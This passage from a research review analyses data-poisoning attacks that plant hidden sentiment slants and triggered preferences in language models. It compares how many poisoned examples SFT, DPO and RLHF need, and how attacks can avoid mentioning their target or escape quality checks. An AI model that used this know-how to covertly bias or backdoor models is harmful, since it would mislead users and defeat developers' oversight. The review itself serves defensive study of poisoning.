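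DPO can also plant a preference through data that never mention its object. Feng and colleagues found that a larger β, which holds the model closer to its reference copy, made the effect stronger. In their experiment on a liking for owls, student models trained on one dataset with β = 0.02 barely acquired the preference, while raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 increased the transfer. A developer who raised β to limit unwanted changes would therefore have strengthened this one. None of these experiments measured sentiment toward a company or a politician.

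Log-linearity doesn't by itself explain why text transfers effects between model families more easily than numbers do. In lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) state the further assumption that ψ is roughly the same in different models. If that held equally for all data, number sequences should transfer effects about as well as text. They transfer much less, so different models presumably represent ordinary language more similarly than arbitrary numbers. The theory explains how faint signals add up, but it needs something like Draganov and colleagues' shared associations to explain why they add up in the same direction in another model.

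### Steering vectors

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied the models using a steering vector, a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They calculated the vector as the average difference between a teacher's activations with and without a system prompt about a favourite animal. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote number sequences, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. When they dropped the system prompt and added the vector instead, the student still acquired the preference.

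The trained student also had a closely aligned direction, and undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the preference. The account predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally learned preferences for those whose vectors most changed the original model's stated favourite, and preferences for four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer at all.

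Blank and colleagues think the same account explains why number sequences rarely work across models. Adding the vector has some effects related to the animal and others specific to the model. After filtering, only the model-specific effects remain in the numbers, and a different model can't use them. In their tests, steering OLMo with its own vector for an animal or emotion made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait.

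Phantom Transfer behaves differently. Draganov and colleagues computed steering vectors for their targets from Gemma 3 4B, used them in place of the system prompt, and trained Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 on the resulting answers. They didn't filter the data, and the slant was obvious. For example, the steered model wrote of "the intricate beauty of God's creation" when asked why someone might visit a zoo. Yet the share of the student models' answers that named the target or something closely related was mostly below 20% and never above 26%.

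This result is weak evidence against Blank and colleagues' account of number sequences, because they expect little transfer between different models, and neither student in the main test was the same model as the teacher. But the result makes it unlikely that Phantom Transfer works by passing on this kind of vector. It is also puzzling, because openly religious text should be able to influence any model through its meaning. The students may have learned to bring God into answers about zoos without changing which religion they named as their favourite.

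The students' weights provide some evidence that they learn something simple in both kinds of experiment. Feng and colleagues broke each student's weight changes into separate directions and kept only the largest ones. A student that had learned to like cats from numbers kept most of that preference with one direction in each weight matrix. A Phantom Transfer student with the same adapter size kept about half of its preference for Catholicism with two directions and nearly all of it with eight.

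### What remains of the implicit trigger

In virtual prompt injection, the model learns where the slant applies from requests that all discuss the target. Phantom Transfer has no such requests. The teacher wrote every answer with the hidden instruction p in its prompt, so the data illustrate a simpler rule than the one that Yan and colleagues defined:

- for every prompt x, M(x) is the response to x with p attached.

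This is indiscriminate poisoning under Yan and colleagues' classification. The result looks selective because an instruction to favour the United Kingdom makes no visible difference to most answers, such as the conversion of 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit. The preference becomes visible when the answer can depend on it, as with a question about a favourite country.

A question about the target can still trigger the slant, but the attacker has not taught the model to limit the slant to the target, so it may also affect related subjects or appear in unrelated answers. In Feng and colleagues' number experiments, many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

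Yan and colleagues tested an early version of this design using random requests. These had much less effect than requests about Biden, but the poisoned examples made up just 1% of the SFT data. Phantom Transfer's much higher figures come from fully poisoned data and a different measure, so they don't show that avoiding the target's subject gives an attacker any advantage other than concealment.

Draganov and colleagues also built a version of the attack with a deliberate trigger. Gemma 3 reworded a set of instructions under a system prompt favouring Reagan, then answered them under one favouring Catholicism. The researchers filtered out references to both and added an equal number of clean examples. The trained models named Catholicism more often when a question about religion mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. Mentioning the United States had a smaller effect. A subject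 can therefore become a trigger even when neither it nor the target appears in the training data. The attack was much less successful with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target.

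## How much poison each kind of training needs

Researchers have tested these attacks with 0.01% to 100% of the training set poisoned. The table lists the main results by training method. A dash means only the share is listed, and a range covers several models or targets.

| Study | Training method | Poisoned examples | Share, and of what | Behaviour planted | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
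| Yan and colleagues | SFT | 26 | 0.05% of SFT examples | Hostility to Joe Biden | Negative answers | 0% to 26% |
| Yan and colleagues | SFT | 520 | 1% of SFT examples | Hostility to Joe Biden | Negative answers | 0% to 44.5% |
| Wan and colleagues | SFT | 100 | About 2% of SFT examples | Reading "James Bond" as positive | Negative texts misclassified | 92.8% |
| *ToxScreen* | SFT | About 70 to 110 | 10% of SFT examples | Hostility to Elon Musk | Negative share of answers that discuss Musk | 55 to 100% |
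| Draganov and colleagues | SFT | Whole dataset | 100% of SFT examples | Liking for a leader, country or religion | Target named as favourite | 6 to 96% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | SFT and RLHF | 2,000 pairs | 4.6% of preference pairs, 2.3% of SFT examples | Mentions of a target in a chosen tone | Prompts whose top-ranked answer has the mention | 0.6 to 100% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, SHP | SFT and RLHF | 3,500 pairs | 1.0% of preference pairs, 5.1% of SFT examples | Mentions of a target in a chosen tone | Prompts whose top-ranked answer has the mention | 1.2 to 99.7% |
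| Fu and colleagues | DPO | About 4,800 pairs | 3% of preference pairs | Mentions of a name after a set question | Rise in mentions | 0.1 to 97.5 points |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | DPO | – | 10% of preference pairs | Hostility to AI | Hostile answers | 1% to between 7 and 30% |
| Das and colleagues | DPO | – | 5% of training examples | Hostility to Joe Biden | Mean negativity, from 0 to 1 | 0.13 to 0.22 |
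| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | About 212 pairs | 0.5% of preference pairs | Harmful answers after a code word | Harmfulness, out of 5 | 3.42 |
| Hillel and colleagues | KTO | 200 | 10% of training examples | A false claim about an invented animal | Multiple-choice answers | 5% to between 51 and 65% |

The poison rates in this table have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the training methods. In the two *Best-of-Venom* rows, the poisoned share of preference pairs was less than a quarter as large for SHP as for HH-RLHF, but the poisoned share of SFT examples was more than twice as large, because SFT uses only one answer for each prompt.

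A high poison rate can also mean very few poisoned examples. *ToxScreen* trained most of its models at a poison rate of 10%, but its dataset sizes imply only about 70 to 110 poisoned examples about Musk. Yan and colleagues' main attack used a rate of 1%, with about five to seven times as many poisoned examples.

Neither number reflects how many times the model was trained on each example. Yan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model made three passes over its data. The *ToxScreen* models made between one and six, with more for the subtler attacks on sentiment. More passes don't always make an attack much stronger. When Fu and colleagues trained Yi-1.5 9B, one of their most resistant models, for up to five passes instead of one, mentions of Tesla and Trump rose by less than 10 percentage points, and not steadily.

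The amount of poison needed also depends on how much control the attacker wants. Baumgärtner and colleagues halved the poison on HH-RLHF to 1,000 pairs and trained new reward models. These scored the planted answer above the best original one 86.2% of the time, compared with 87.8% with the full amount. But they scored a good original answer above one that mentioned the target in the wrong tone only 20.6% of the time, down from 78.7%. Half the poison was enough to make the reward models favour mentions of the target, but not to make them mark down mentions in the wrong tone. The researchers did not train language models with these reward models, so the effect on the language models' answers is unknown.

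### The dose curve for Joe Biden

Yan and colleagues provide the best evidence on how sentiment changes with the amount of poison, because they varied the amount while keeping the target, model and measure the same.

| Poisoned examples | Share of SFT examples | Negative answers about Biden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 26 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 52 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 260 | 0.5% | 44.5% |
| 520 | 1% | 44.5% |
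| 1,040 | 2% | No further rise |

The first 26 poisoned examples added 26 points, the next 26 added 14, and the following 208 added only 4.5. Adding more beyond these 260 made no difference.

The curve levels off because some test questions, such as a request to introduce Biden's key achievements, leave little room for criticism. Even text-davinci-003, which wrote the poisoned answers, gave negative answers only 44.0% of the time when the researchers explicitly told it to be negative. Taking 44.0% as the maximum, 26 examples produced about 59% of the possible effect and 52 examples about 91%.

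More poison might still have made the criticism harsher, which this measure would miss.

Yan and colleagues also trained Alpaca to insert a useless line of code into Python programs. This attack began to work only when 0.5% of the SFT examples were poisoned, ten times the lowest rate that worked for Biden, and its effect levelled off at 2%. They suggest that the pattern was harder to learn because the line could appear anywhere in the program.

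### Does the number or the percentage matter?

Training on more clean data protects a developer only if an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. In that case, doubling the clean data halves the attacker's influence.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Nearly the same number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though their share of the largest dataset was less than a fortieth of their share of the smallest. The larger models also had the larger datasets in these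 main experiments, so faster learning by large models might have offset the smaller share of poison. Souly and colleagues therefore varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data separately in smaller experiments, and they report the same pattern in fine-tuning.

Phantom Transfer gave the opposite result. Its success depended on the share of poisoned examples and not on their number.

The two results are compatible if clean examples weaken an attack mainly when they teach the model to behave differently in the same situation. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the SFT data contain k slanted answers and m ordinary answers to questions about a target, and the model gives a slanted answer with probability q. The loss on these examples is

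−k log q − m log(1 − q),

which is lowest when

q = k / (k + m).

Examples about other subjects do not appear in this formula, so adding a million cake recipes would not change the best value of q. In a real model, they could still interfere because all subjects share the same weights.

In a conventional backdoor attack, ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so m stays close to zero however large the dataset becomes. In Phantom Transfer, the poisoned and clean examples answer the same kind of general instruction, so nearly every clean example competes with the poison, and adding more raises m.

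### Clean examples about the target

Yan and colleagues ran a dilution experiment that added unslanted examples about Biden to 260 poisoned ones, and their results allow a rough test of this explanation. The third column below shows the 44.5% ceiling multiplied by the poisoned share of the examples about Biden, excluding the seven requests about him already in Alpaca's data.

| Unslanted examples added | Poisoned share of examples about Biden | Negative answers predicted | Negative answers observed |
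|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 67% | 29.7% | 29.0% |
| 260 | 50% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| 390 | 40% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| 520 | 33% | 14.8% | 13.0% |

The prediction is close for the first two additions and slightly too high for the others. The poison rate, as usually defined, was 0.5% in every row, but negative answers fell by more than two-thirds.

Clean examples about other subjects protected the model much less than clean examples about Biden did. In the dose experiment, 26 poisoned examples among about 52,000 others, nearly all unrelated to Biden, made 26% of answers negative. In the dilution experiment, ten times as many poisoned examples made only 13.0% negative, because the training data also included 520 clean examples about Biden.

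The formula does not always hold. With only 26 poisoned examples, the slanted answers outnumbered Alpaca's seven clean requests about Biden by almost four to one, so the formula predicts about 35% negative answers. The model gave 26%, probably because it had too few examples to learn the slant fully. For the inserted line of code, adding clean examples reduced insertions much more than the formula predicts. With 260 poisoned examples and no clean Python examples, the model inserted the line 29.3% of the time. With twice as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the rate fell to 1.2%, compared with a predicted rate of about 10%.

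Yan and colleagues kept the size of the dataset nearly constant when they varied the amount of poison, so the number and percentage of poisoned examples rose together. A direct test of which one matters for sentiment would keep the number of poisoned examples about a politician fixed at, say, 50 and add increasing amounts of clean data about other subjects. Neither their study nor *ToxScreen* did this. *ToxScreen* includes models trained at poison rates of 1, 5 and 10%, but for the attack on Musk it reports only the strongest result for each model.

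A developer can dilute poisoned data with clean examples only for subjects it thinks of in advance. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can easily add clean code in popular programming languages but would find it hard to cover every controversial topic.

### The same poison in SFT and in DPO

Fu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of DPO and SFT. In their main experiments, they used DPO to make models mention a name whenever a prompt ended with a set question. They then trained the same behaviour into three of the models with SFT. The table shows the increase in mentions, averaged over Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration.

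| Model | Poisoned through DPO | Poisoned through SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 3.6 points | 86.4 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5 points | 95.3 points |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 81.9 points | 96.7 points |

Poisoning was more effective in SFT than in DPO for all three models, and Phi-2 went from almost immune under DPO to highly vulnerable under SFT. DPO's relative objective probably explains much of the gap. An attacker who can choose between the two stages would probably need less poison in SFT, at least to make a model mention a name. *Best-of-Venom* doesn't show how RLHF compares, because its attack always poisoned the SFT data too.

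The choice among methods similar to DPO mattered less. A separate attack made Llama 2 7B's answers less helpful or more harmful after a trigger. Its average effect was 30.0 with DPO. IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting, was the most resistant of four alternatives, with an effect of 22.7. The other three had effects between 27.6 and 28.6.

### The dose law in PoisonBench

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate in DPO from 0.01% to 5% of the preference pairs. They fitted the results with a formula of the form

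log f = a·r + b,

where f is the share of answers that mention the name, r is the poison rate as a fraction, and a and b are constants for each model and name. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, a is 143.37 and b is −7.41. Each additional percentage point of poison then multiplies the share of answers mentioning Tesla by about 4.2.

For Llama 3 8B, Fu and colleagues' formula gives a 0.06% rate of Tesla mentions with no poison, 0.07% when 0.1% of the pairs are poisoned, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The first poisoned pairs have almost no effect in this case, and most of the increase comes between 3% and 5%. This casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour.

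The formula also predicts poorly at the upper end of the range. Three of the six published fits give impossible shares of more than 100% at poison rates the researchers tested. The fit for Llama 3 8B and Trump passes 100% at a poison rate of about 2.7%. Another fit, for Qwen1.5 14B and Tesla, gives 6.5% at a 3% poison rate, although the main results show an increase of 65 points at that rate. The fits describe how mentions grow at some poison rates, but an attacker or a developer can't rely on them to predict the effect of a given rate.

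The curve has the opposite shape to the one for Biden, which rose steeply and then levelled off. Both could be parts of one S-shaped curve, in which a model learns slowly at first, then quickly, and then approaches a ceiling. SFT might get through the slow early part within a few dozen examples, while DPO might need thousands of pairs. This is only a possible explanation, because the two experiments also planted different behaviours in different models.

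Fu and colleagues counted mentions of a name, so the dose law does not describe sentiment. When they later classified the tone of Llama 3 8B's answers that mentioned Tesla, 46% were positive, 41% neutral and 13% negative. The poisoned examples had been written to include the name naturally, with no requirement to praise or criticize it. An attacker who wanted a particular tone would probably need more poisoned pairs or different ones, as the reward models in *Best-of-Venom* did.

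### Do larger models need less?

If larger models learn faster from the same data, they should also need fewer poisoned examples. Most of the evidence on sentiment supports this, with some exceptions.

Yan and colleagues trained four sizes of Alpaca with LoRA, and poisoned examples made up 1% of the SFT data for each. Each cell gives the share of negative answers from the clean model, then from the poisoned one.

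| Parameters | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.5%, 33.0% | 3.0%, 61.0% | 12.5%, 16.0% |
| 13 billion | 1.5%, 35.5% | 4.5%, 56.5% | 14.0%, 16.5% |
| 30 billion | 1.0%, 39.0% | 5.0%, 65.5% | 11.5%, 21.0% |
| 65 billion | 0.5%, 40.5% | 5.5%, 72.5% | 15.5%, 28.0% |

The largest model was the most affected on all three targets, although the 13-billion-parameter model was slightly less negative about OpenAI than the smallest. The increase with size mostly brought models closer to a ceiling, the level text-davinci-003 reached when openly told to be negative. With LoRA, the smallest model fell well short of that level, and the largest came within about six points of it on every target. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model already came close to it, and moving to 13 billion parameters changed little.

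The inserted line of code was again an exception, as the 13-billion-parameter model learned it less well than the 7-billion-parameter one. Yan and colleagues suggest that the line acts as noise because it is unrelated to the request, and that larger models may resist noise better.

Wan and colleagues found a larger effect of model size in 2023, when they trained models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on data containing the same 100 poisoned examples. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many texts as the smallest. The larger models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate.

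Bowen and colleagues estimated how learned bias changed with the logarithm of parameter count across 24 models. After five passes over the data, larger models had learned significantly more hostility to Biden. Gemma 2 was probably an exception, so this average trend may not hold within any one model family.

Fu and colleagues found an even less regular relationship between model size and the poison's effect. With DPO, the average increase in mentions was 36.8 points in the Qwen1.5 model with 4 billion parameters and 81.9 in the one with 14 billion. But in Llama 2, it fell from 66.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 12.0 at 13 billion. In Qwen2.5, it rose to 78.3 points at 14 billion parameters, then fell to 54.0 at 32 billion.

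The effect of a reward model's size depended on the dataset. On HH-RLHF, Baumgärtner and colleagues found that preference for planted answers fell from 87.8% to 73.6% when they replaced their FLAN-T5 reward model with a smaller version. Almost all of this drop came from the attacks that planted hostility. On SHP, the smaller reward model was as easy to poison as the larger one.

The 2026 results from *ToxScreen* can't isolate the effect of model size, but they show that a current model with 70 billion parameters can learn the slant fully and one with 1 billion can come close.

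### What theory proves about RLHF and DPO

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied the amount of poison mathematically. They asked how few preference pairs an attacker must add so that the trained model ends up close to a model of the attacker's choosing. Their proofs rest on strong assumptions:

- The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, r(x, a) = ω · φ(x, a), where φ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and answer and ω is a list of weights.
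- The language model has a similarly simple form. It gives an answer a probability proportional to e^(θ · ψ(x, a)), where ψ is another list of features and θ holds the model's weights.
- The attacker knows the clean data, the reference model and the training method, and can write a pair of answers that differ in exactly the desired way.
- Training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The loss includes a penalty of strength λ, which keeps ω small in RLHF and keeps θ close to the reference model in DPO.

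For RLHF, the argument amounts to balancing forces. Suppose the attacker wants the reward model to have weights ω† and adds n copies of one pair, whose preferred answer leads by z points under those weights. Training will settle at ω† only if the push from the copies equals the combined pull of the penalty and the clean pairs in the other direction. Along ω†, each copy contributes

z / (1 + e^z).

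The pair has little effect on the weights if z is small, or if z is large, because the reward model then already ranks the pair correctly. The best value of z is about 1.28, where each copy contributes about 0.278. The number of copies needed is therefore the opposing pull divided by 0.278, rounded up.

In this simple model, a clean pair adds resistance only if its two answers differ in something the attacker is trying to change. A pair comparing two cake recipes would add no resistance to a new preference about Coca-Cola. This is consistent with the difference between related and unrelated clean data in SFT.

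Nika and colleagues' general result for RLHF is more pessimistic about the attacker's task. For N clean pairs, and with one answer per prompt, it guarantees that an attacker needs no more than

(λ‖ω†‖² + 2N‖ω†‖) / 0.278

poisoned pairs, rounded up, where ‖ω†‖ is the length of the list of weights. The number grows with N because the proof allows every clean pair to resist as strongly as it possibly could. But this is an upper bound, meaning that so many pairs would always be enough. It does not prove that an attacker needs more poison when the dataset grows, so it doesn't conflict with Souly and colleagues' near-constant number.

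For DPO, there is also a lower bound, a number below which no attack can succeed. Let d be the distance between the weights of the attacker's chosen model and those of the reference model, and let ε be the permitted squared error in the weights. Leaving rounding aside, the attacker needs at least

(λ / 0.278) · (d − √ε)² − N

poisoned pairs. If the attacker supplies the whole dataset, N is zero and the number grows roughly with the square of the distance. The proof also gives an upper bound of the same form for this case, though the two hold for different values of ε.

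The lower bound is uninformative when there are many clean pairs. In an invented example with λ = 1, d = 10 and a negligible ε, an attacker who supplies all the data needs about 360 pairs. If the developer already has 44,000 clean pairs, as in the HH-RLHF subset that Baumgärtner and colleagues used, the bound is negative, so even an attack with no poison satisfies it.

Nika and colleagues divide the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF. The ratio rises as the attacker's chosen model moves further from the reference model, and they conclude that DPO then stays closer to the reference than RLHF does. The comparison holds only if the distance is large or the clean dataset is small. They consider this condition reasonable because attackers often want a model that differs greatly from the original.

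In sentiment steering, the attacker usually wants to change the model on a single subject, so the distance may well be small, and the clean dataset is usually large. Under those conditions, the theorem does not establish whether DPO or RLHF needs more poison. None of the experiments in the table tested both methods with the same poisoned pairs.

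## Which targets are easier to steer, and in which direction

The effect of a given amount of poison also depends on the target and on whether the attacker wants praise or criticism. Results conflict on which is easier to plant. In *Best-of-Venom*, praise spread much further than hostility. Das and colleagues could hardly make a model more favourable, while Yan and colleagues succeeded in both directions.

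### Praise and blame in three studies

Baumgärtner and colleagues tried both tones on every target. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose top-ranked answer mentioned the target in the intended tone after three rounds of selection.

| Target | HH-RLHF, praise | HH-RLHF, blame | SHP, praise | SHP, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifa | 100.0 | 55.7 | 99.7 | 38.9 |
| Coca-Cola | 99.9 | 11.2 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
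| Pfizer | 99.9 | 0.6 | 99.5 | 18.4 |
| Planned Parenthood | 99.5 | 75.2 | 96.3 | 1.2 |
| Refugees | 99.7 | 1.9 | 33.9 | 16.4 |
| Shell | 99.9 | 52.2 | 93.4 | 3.0 |

Attacks that steered toward praise had higher success rates than hostile ones in all twelve comparisons. The paper reports favourable rates of at least 95% for all six targets on HH-RLHF and four of six on SHP, although Shell passes 95% on SHP only if mentions in any tone count. Five of the hostile attacks had success rates of 3% or less. Mistakes by the judge model can't explain those five failures, because the poisoned models mentioned the target, in any tone, in at most 4.3% of answers.

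Das and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their 120 results for favourable steering cover three targets, four poison rates and several attacks, some of which use code words. The clean model's mean negativity score was 0.13, and the lowest score among the 120 results was 0.10. Half of the 24 models trained with SFT on Llama 2's own favourable answers became slightly more negative than the clean model.

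Yan and colleagues made Alpaca more favourable to all three targets by poisoning 1% of its SFT examples. Positive answers rose from 82.5% to 93% for Joe Biden, from 82% to 97% for OpenAI and from 35.5% to 73% for abortion. The gains for Biden and OpenAI are much smaller than those from negative steering. The researchers attribute this to there being "less room" for praise.

Clean Alpaca also followed a written request for praise more readily than one for criticism. With a request for praise in the prompt, 90.5% of its answers about Biden were positive, only 2.5 points below the poisoned model. With a request for criticism, its share of negative answers was 33.5 points below the poisoned model's. The pattern was the same for OpenAI, so for these two targets poisoning gave an attacker much less advantage over simply asking when the aim was praise. The reverse was true for abortion, where poisoning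 beat the written request by 11.5 points for praise and 6.5 for criticism.

Positive steering also lowered response quality less than negative steering did. GPT-4's quality ratings fell by 0.7 points for Biden, 1.0 for OpenAI and 0.7 for abortion, compared with 2.0, 2.6 and 1.0 under negative steering. A developer who checked for a drop in quality would therefore be more likely to miss a favourable slant than an unfavourable one.

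### How much room each direction had

One way to allow for the different starting points is to divide the change by the share of answers that did not already have the wanted tone:

(after − before) / (100 − before).

For praise of Biden, this gives 10.5 / 17.5, or 60%. Yan and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it uses only their figures.

Some questions leave no room for a slant, so the last column of the table instead shows progress toward the rate at which text-davinci-003 took the wanted tone when the researchers openly told it to. Text-davinci-003 was the teacher model that wrote the poisoned answers.

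| Target and wanted tone | Clean model | Poisoned model | Share of available room | Share of the way to the teacher's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93.0% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0% | 97.0% | 83.3% | 96.8% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73.0% | 58.1% | 78.1% |
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.5% | 101.1% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6.0% | 72.0% | 70.2% | 93.6% |
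| Abortion, negative | 10.0% | 32.0% | 24.4% | 91.7% |

Praise was easier to instill than criticism for all three targets when measured against the available room. Relative to the teacher's rate, however, Alpaca learned criticism of Biden and abortion more completely than praise, with little difference for OpenAI. Alpaca evidently learned the negative slant very well, but negative steering left more of the room unused because even the teacher, when told to be negative, was negative in only 34 to 76.5% of its answers.

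Neither calculation accounts for how far an answer has to move. Clean Alpaca gave positive answers to 82.5% of the Biden questions, neutral answers to 17.5% and negative answers to none. After negative steering, 44.5% of the answers were negative, so at least 27% must have changed from positive to negative. Positive steering only had to move neutral answers slightly above zero on the judge's scale.

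### How far this reconciles the studies

*Best-of-Venom* used test prompts unrelated to its targets. A clean model would rarely mention those targets in either tone, so both kinds of attack started near zero, and room for improvement does not affect the comparison. Praise did better, which fits the calculation based on available room.

Measuring each change as a share of the largest possible change narrows the gap between favourable and hostile steering in Das and colleagues' results but does not close it. Their negativity score can fall by at most 0.13 from the clean level but can rise by 0.87. When they repeated virtual prompt injection with GPT-4's answers and 5% of the training examples poisoned, favourable steering lowered the Biden score by 0.03, or 23% of the possible fall. Hostile steering raised it by 0.32, or 37% of the possible rise. For OpenAI, the shares were 15% for favourable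 steering and 44% for hostile steering, while for abortion they were nearly equal, at 15% and 14%. The shares for favourable steering are very rough because the scores are rounded to two decimal places.

A larger difference is in what the judge measured. Das and colleagues used a negativity scale that barely separates a neutral answer from an enthusiastic one, while Yan and colleagues counted a change from neutral to supportive as a success. More than half of clean Alpaca's answers about abortion were neutral. The two studies also steered different models, Alpaca and Llama 2 Chat. Separating the effect of the scale from that of the model would require rating both models' answers on one scale that runs from hostile to favourable.

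The scale can't explain why hostility did so poorly in *Best-of-Venom*. Baumgärtner and colleagues planted equal numbers of praising and hostile answers in each dataset. After SFT, the wanted mention appeared for an average of 9.6% of HH-RLHF prompts when it was praise and 1.3% when it was blame. On SHP, the averages were 19.3% and 6.3%. Praise was therefore already more common before the rounds of selection began, and selection tends to amplify behavior that is already present.

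On HH-RLHF, the reward models added to the advantage of praise. A clean reward model preferred praise of the target to blame in 64.4% of pairs. After poisoning, the reward models preferred the planted answer to the best original one 95.2% of the time when it was favourable and 80.4% when it was hostile. On SHP, the clean reward model had no such preference, and the poisoned ones favoured both kinds of planted answer almost equally, at 91.2% and 88.5%. Steering toward praise still worked much better there, so much of the advantage probably came from the language model, which imitated praise more readily.

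### Is praise harder to learn?

Das and colleagues agree with Yan and colleagues that a model's positive starting point limits favourable steering. They also propose that favourable answers are harder for the model to learn, and they looked for evidence in the probabilities that clean Llama 2 gave to the training answers. One of their measures was perplexity, which is higher when a text is less expected. A perplexity of 6 means that the model was about as unsure of each next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. Their other measure was the margin

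log π(hostile answer | x) − log π(favourable answer | x),

which is positive when the hostile answer is the more likely of the two.

| Target | Perplexity, favourable | Perplexity, hostile | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 6.07 | 5.59 | 9.77 |
| Joe Biden | 7.24 | 5.39 | 18.89 |
| OpenAI | 7.53 | 6.03 | 21.52 |

The hostile answers were more probable for every target. Das and colleagues conclude that hostility is easier to reinforce because it is closer to what the model has already learned.

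The measurements do not establish this. SFT's training signal is strongest on words the model gives low probability, so less expected answers might change the model more, not less. The figures also cover whole texts, so the favourable answers could be less expected because of their style or vocabulary rather than their opinion. The margin also depends on length, because each extra word lowers an answer's probability.

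Hostile steering in the virtual prompt injection runs was weakest for abortion and strongest for OpenAI. This matches the order of the margins, but three targets are too few to show a pattern. *Best-of-Venom* is also evidence against a general rule that praise is harder to learn.

### Do much-discussed subjects resist steering?

Yan and colleagues instead suggest that a model's attitude toward a target is easier to override when its pre-training data contains less text about that target. People have argued about abortion for decades, so the data contains a great deal about it, while OpenAI was a fairly recent subject in 2023. This would explain why negative answers rose by 66 points for OpenAI and only 22 for abortion.

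Their results give reason to doubt this explanation. Alpaca got more than 90% of the way to the teacher's rate for criticism of abortion, so it hardly resisted the poison. Favourable steering also moved abortion by 37.5 points, more than either of the other targets. If long exposure made a subject resist change, it should have done so in both directions.

Das and colleagues later nearly eliminated the difference between abortion and the other targets by having GPT-4 write its normal answer and then add the slanted one. At a poison rate of 5%, negativity reached 0.52 for abortion and 0.53 for both Biden and OpenAI, compared with 0.25, 0.45 and 0.51 without the normal answer in front. So abortion's lower score was due more to the format of the poisoned answers than to the topic being inherently harder to steer. However, the judge did not know the target, so it would also have counted an answer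 that was harsh about opponents of abortion as negative.

Coca-Cola is at least as familiar as any other company in these studies, and its results depended mostly on the dataset. The model praised it on 99.9% of prompts with HH-RLHF and 6.1% with SHP. Baumgärtner and colleagues chose some targets that people mention more often than others, but did not test whether frequency of mention predicted success.

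### Thirty public figures

Draganov and colleagues made the broadest comparison of targets. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write 10,000 answers favouring each of 30 public figures, then trained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on one figure's answers at a time. They asked each model 50 questions such as "Who is your personal hero?" and measured how much more often it named the figure than before training.

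They also measured how much each model liked the person beforehand. They asked it which of two people was more admirable, pairing each figure with all 29 others, and recorded the share of comparisons that the person won. These eight people show the range of results:

| Person | Comparisons won, 27B | Rise in mentions, 4B | Rise, 12B | Rise, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson Mandela | 92.5% | 40 points | 50 points | 48 points |
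| Marie Curie | 89.7% | 58 points | 38 points | 46 points |
| Rosa Parks | 81.6% | 6 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Richard Feynman | 69.5% | 0 points | 0 points | 2 points |
| George Orwell | 66.7% | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Neil Armstrong | 39.7% | 0 points | 20 points | 54 points |
| LeBron James | 13.8% | 2 points | 2 points | 20 points |
| Al Capone | 3.5% | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |

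People the model already favored tended to gain more, but only weakly. In the published figures for all 30 people, the correlation is about 0.53 in the two smaller models and 0.41 in the largest, so prior favorability accounts for roughly 28% of the variation in gains in the smaller models and 17% in the largest. Armstrong gained the most in the largest model despite losing most of his comparisons.

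The average rise grew with model size, from 7 points to 9 to 13.5. But even in the largest model, the rise was 20 points or more for only eight of the 30 people.

Targets the model already liked may seem easier to promote partly because the questions let it name only one favourite. A small push is enough for someone near the top but makes no visible difference for someone far down. Suppose the poison multiplies the odds of naming a person by 20. Someone the model named 10% of the time would rise to 69%, but someone at 0.1% would reach only 2%. The poison may have made the model more favourable to Orwell without making him its first choice.

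The comparison also doesn't test Yan and colleagues' idea about familiarity. All 30 people are famous, and a model can have learned a great deal about someone without describing them favorably. A fair test would need obscure targets too. The experiment covered only praise, so it can't show whether negative steering is harder when the model already describes the target favorably.

### Praise for Stalin

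The choice of teacher model can determine whether an attack works for a particular target. When GPT-4.1 wrote the answers meant to promote Joseph Stalin, none of Draganov and colleagues' four student models named him as a favourite in more than 2% of answers. The same four models named Ronald Reagan in 34 to 92% of answers after training on GPT-4.1's answers promoting him.

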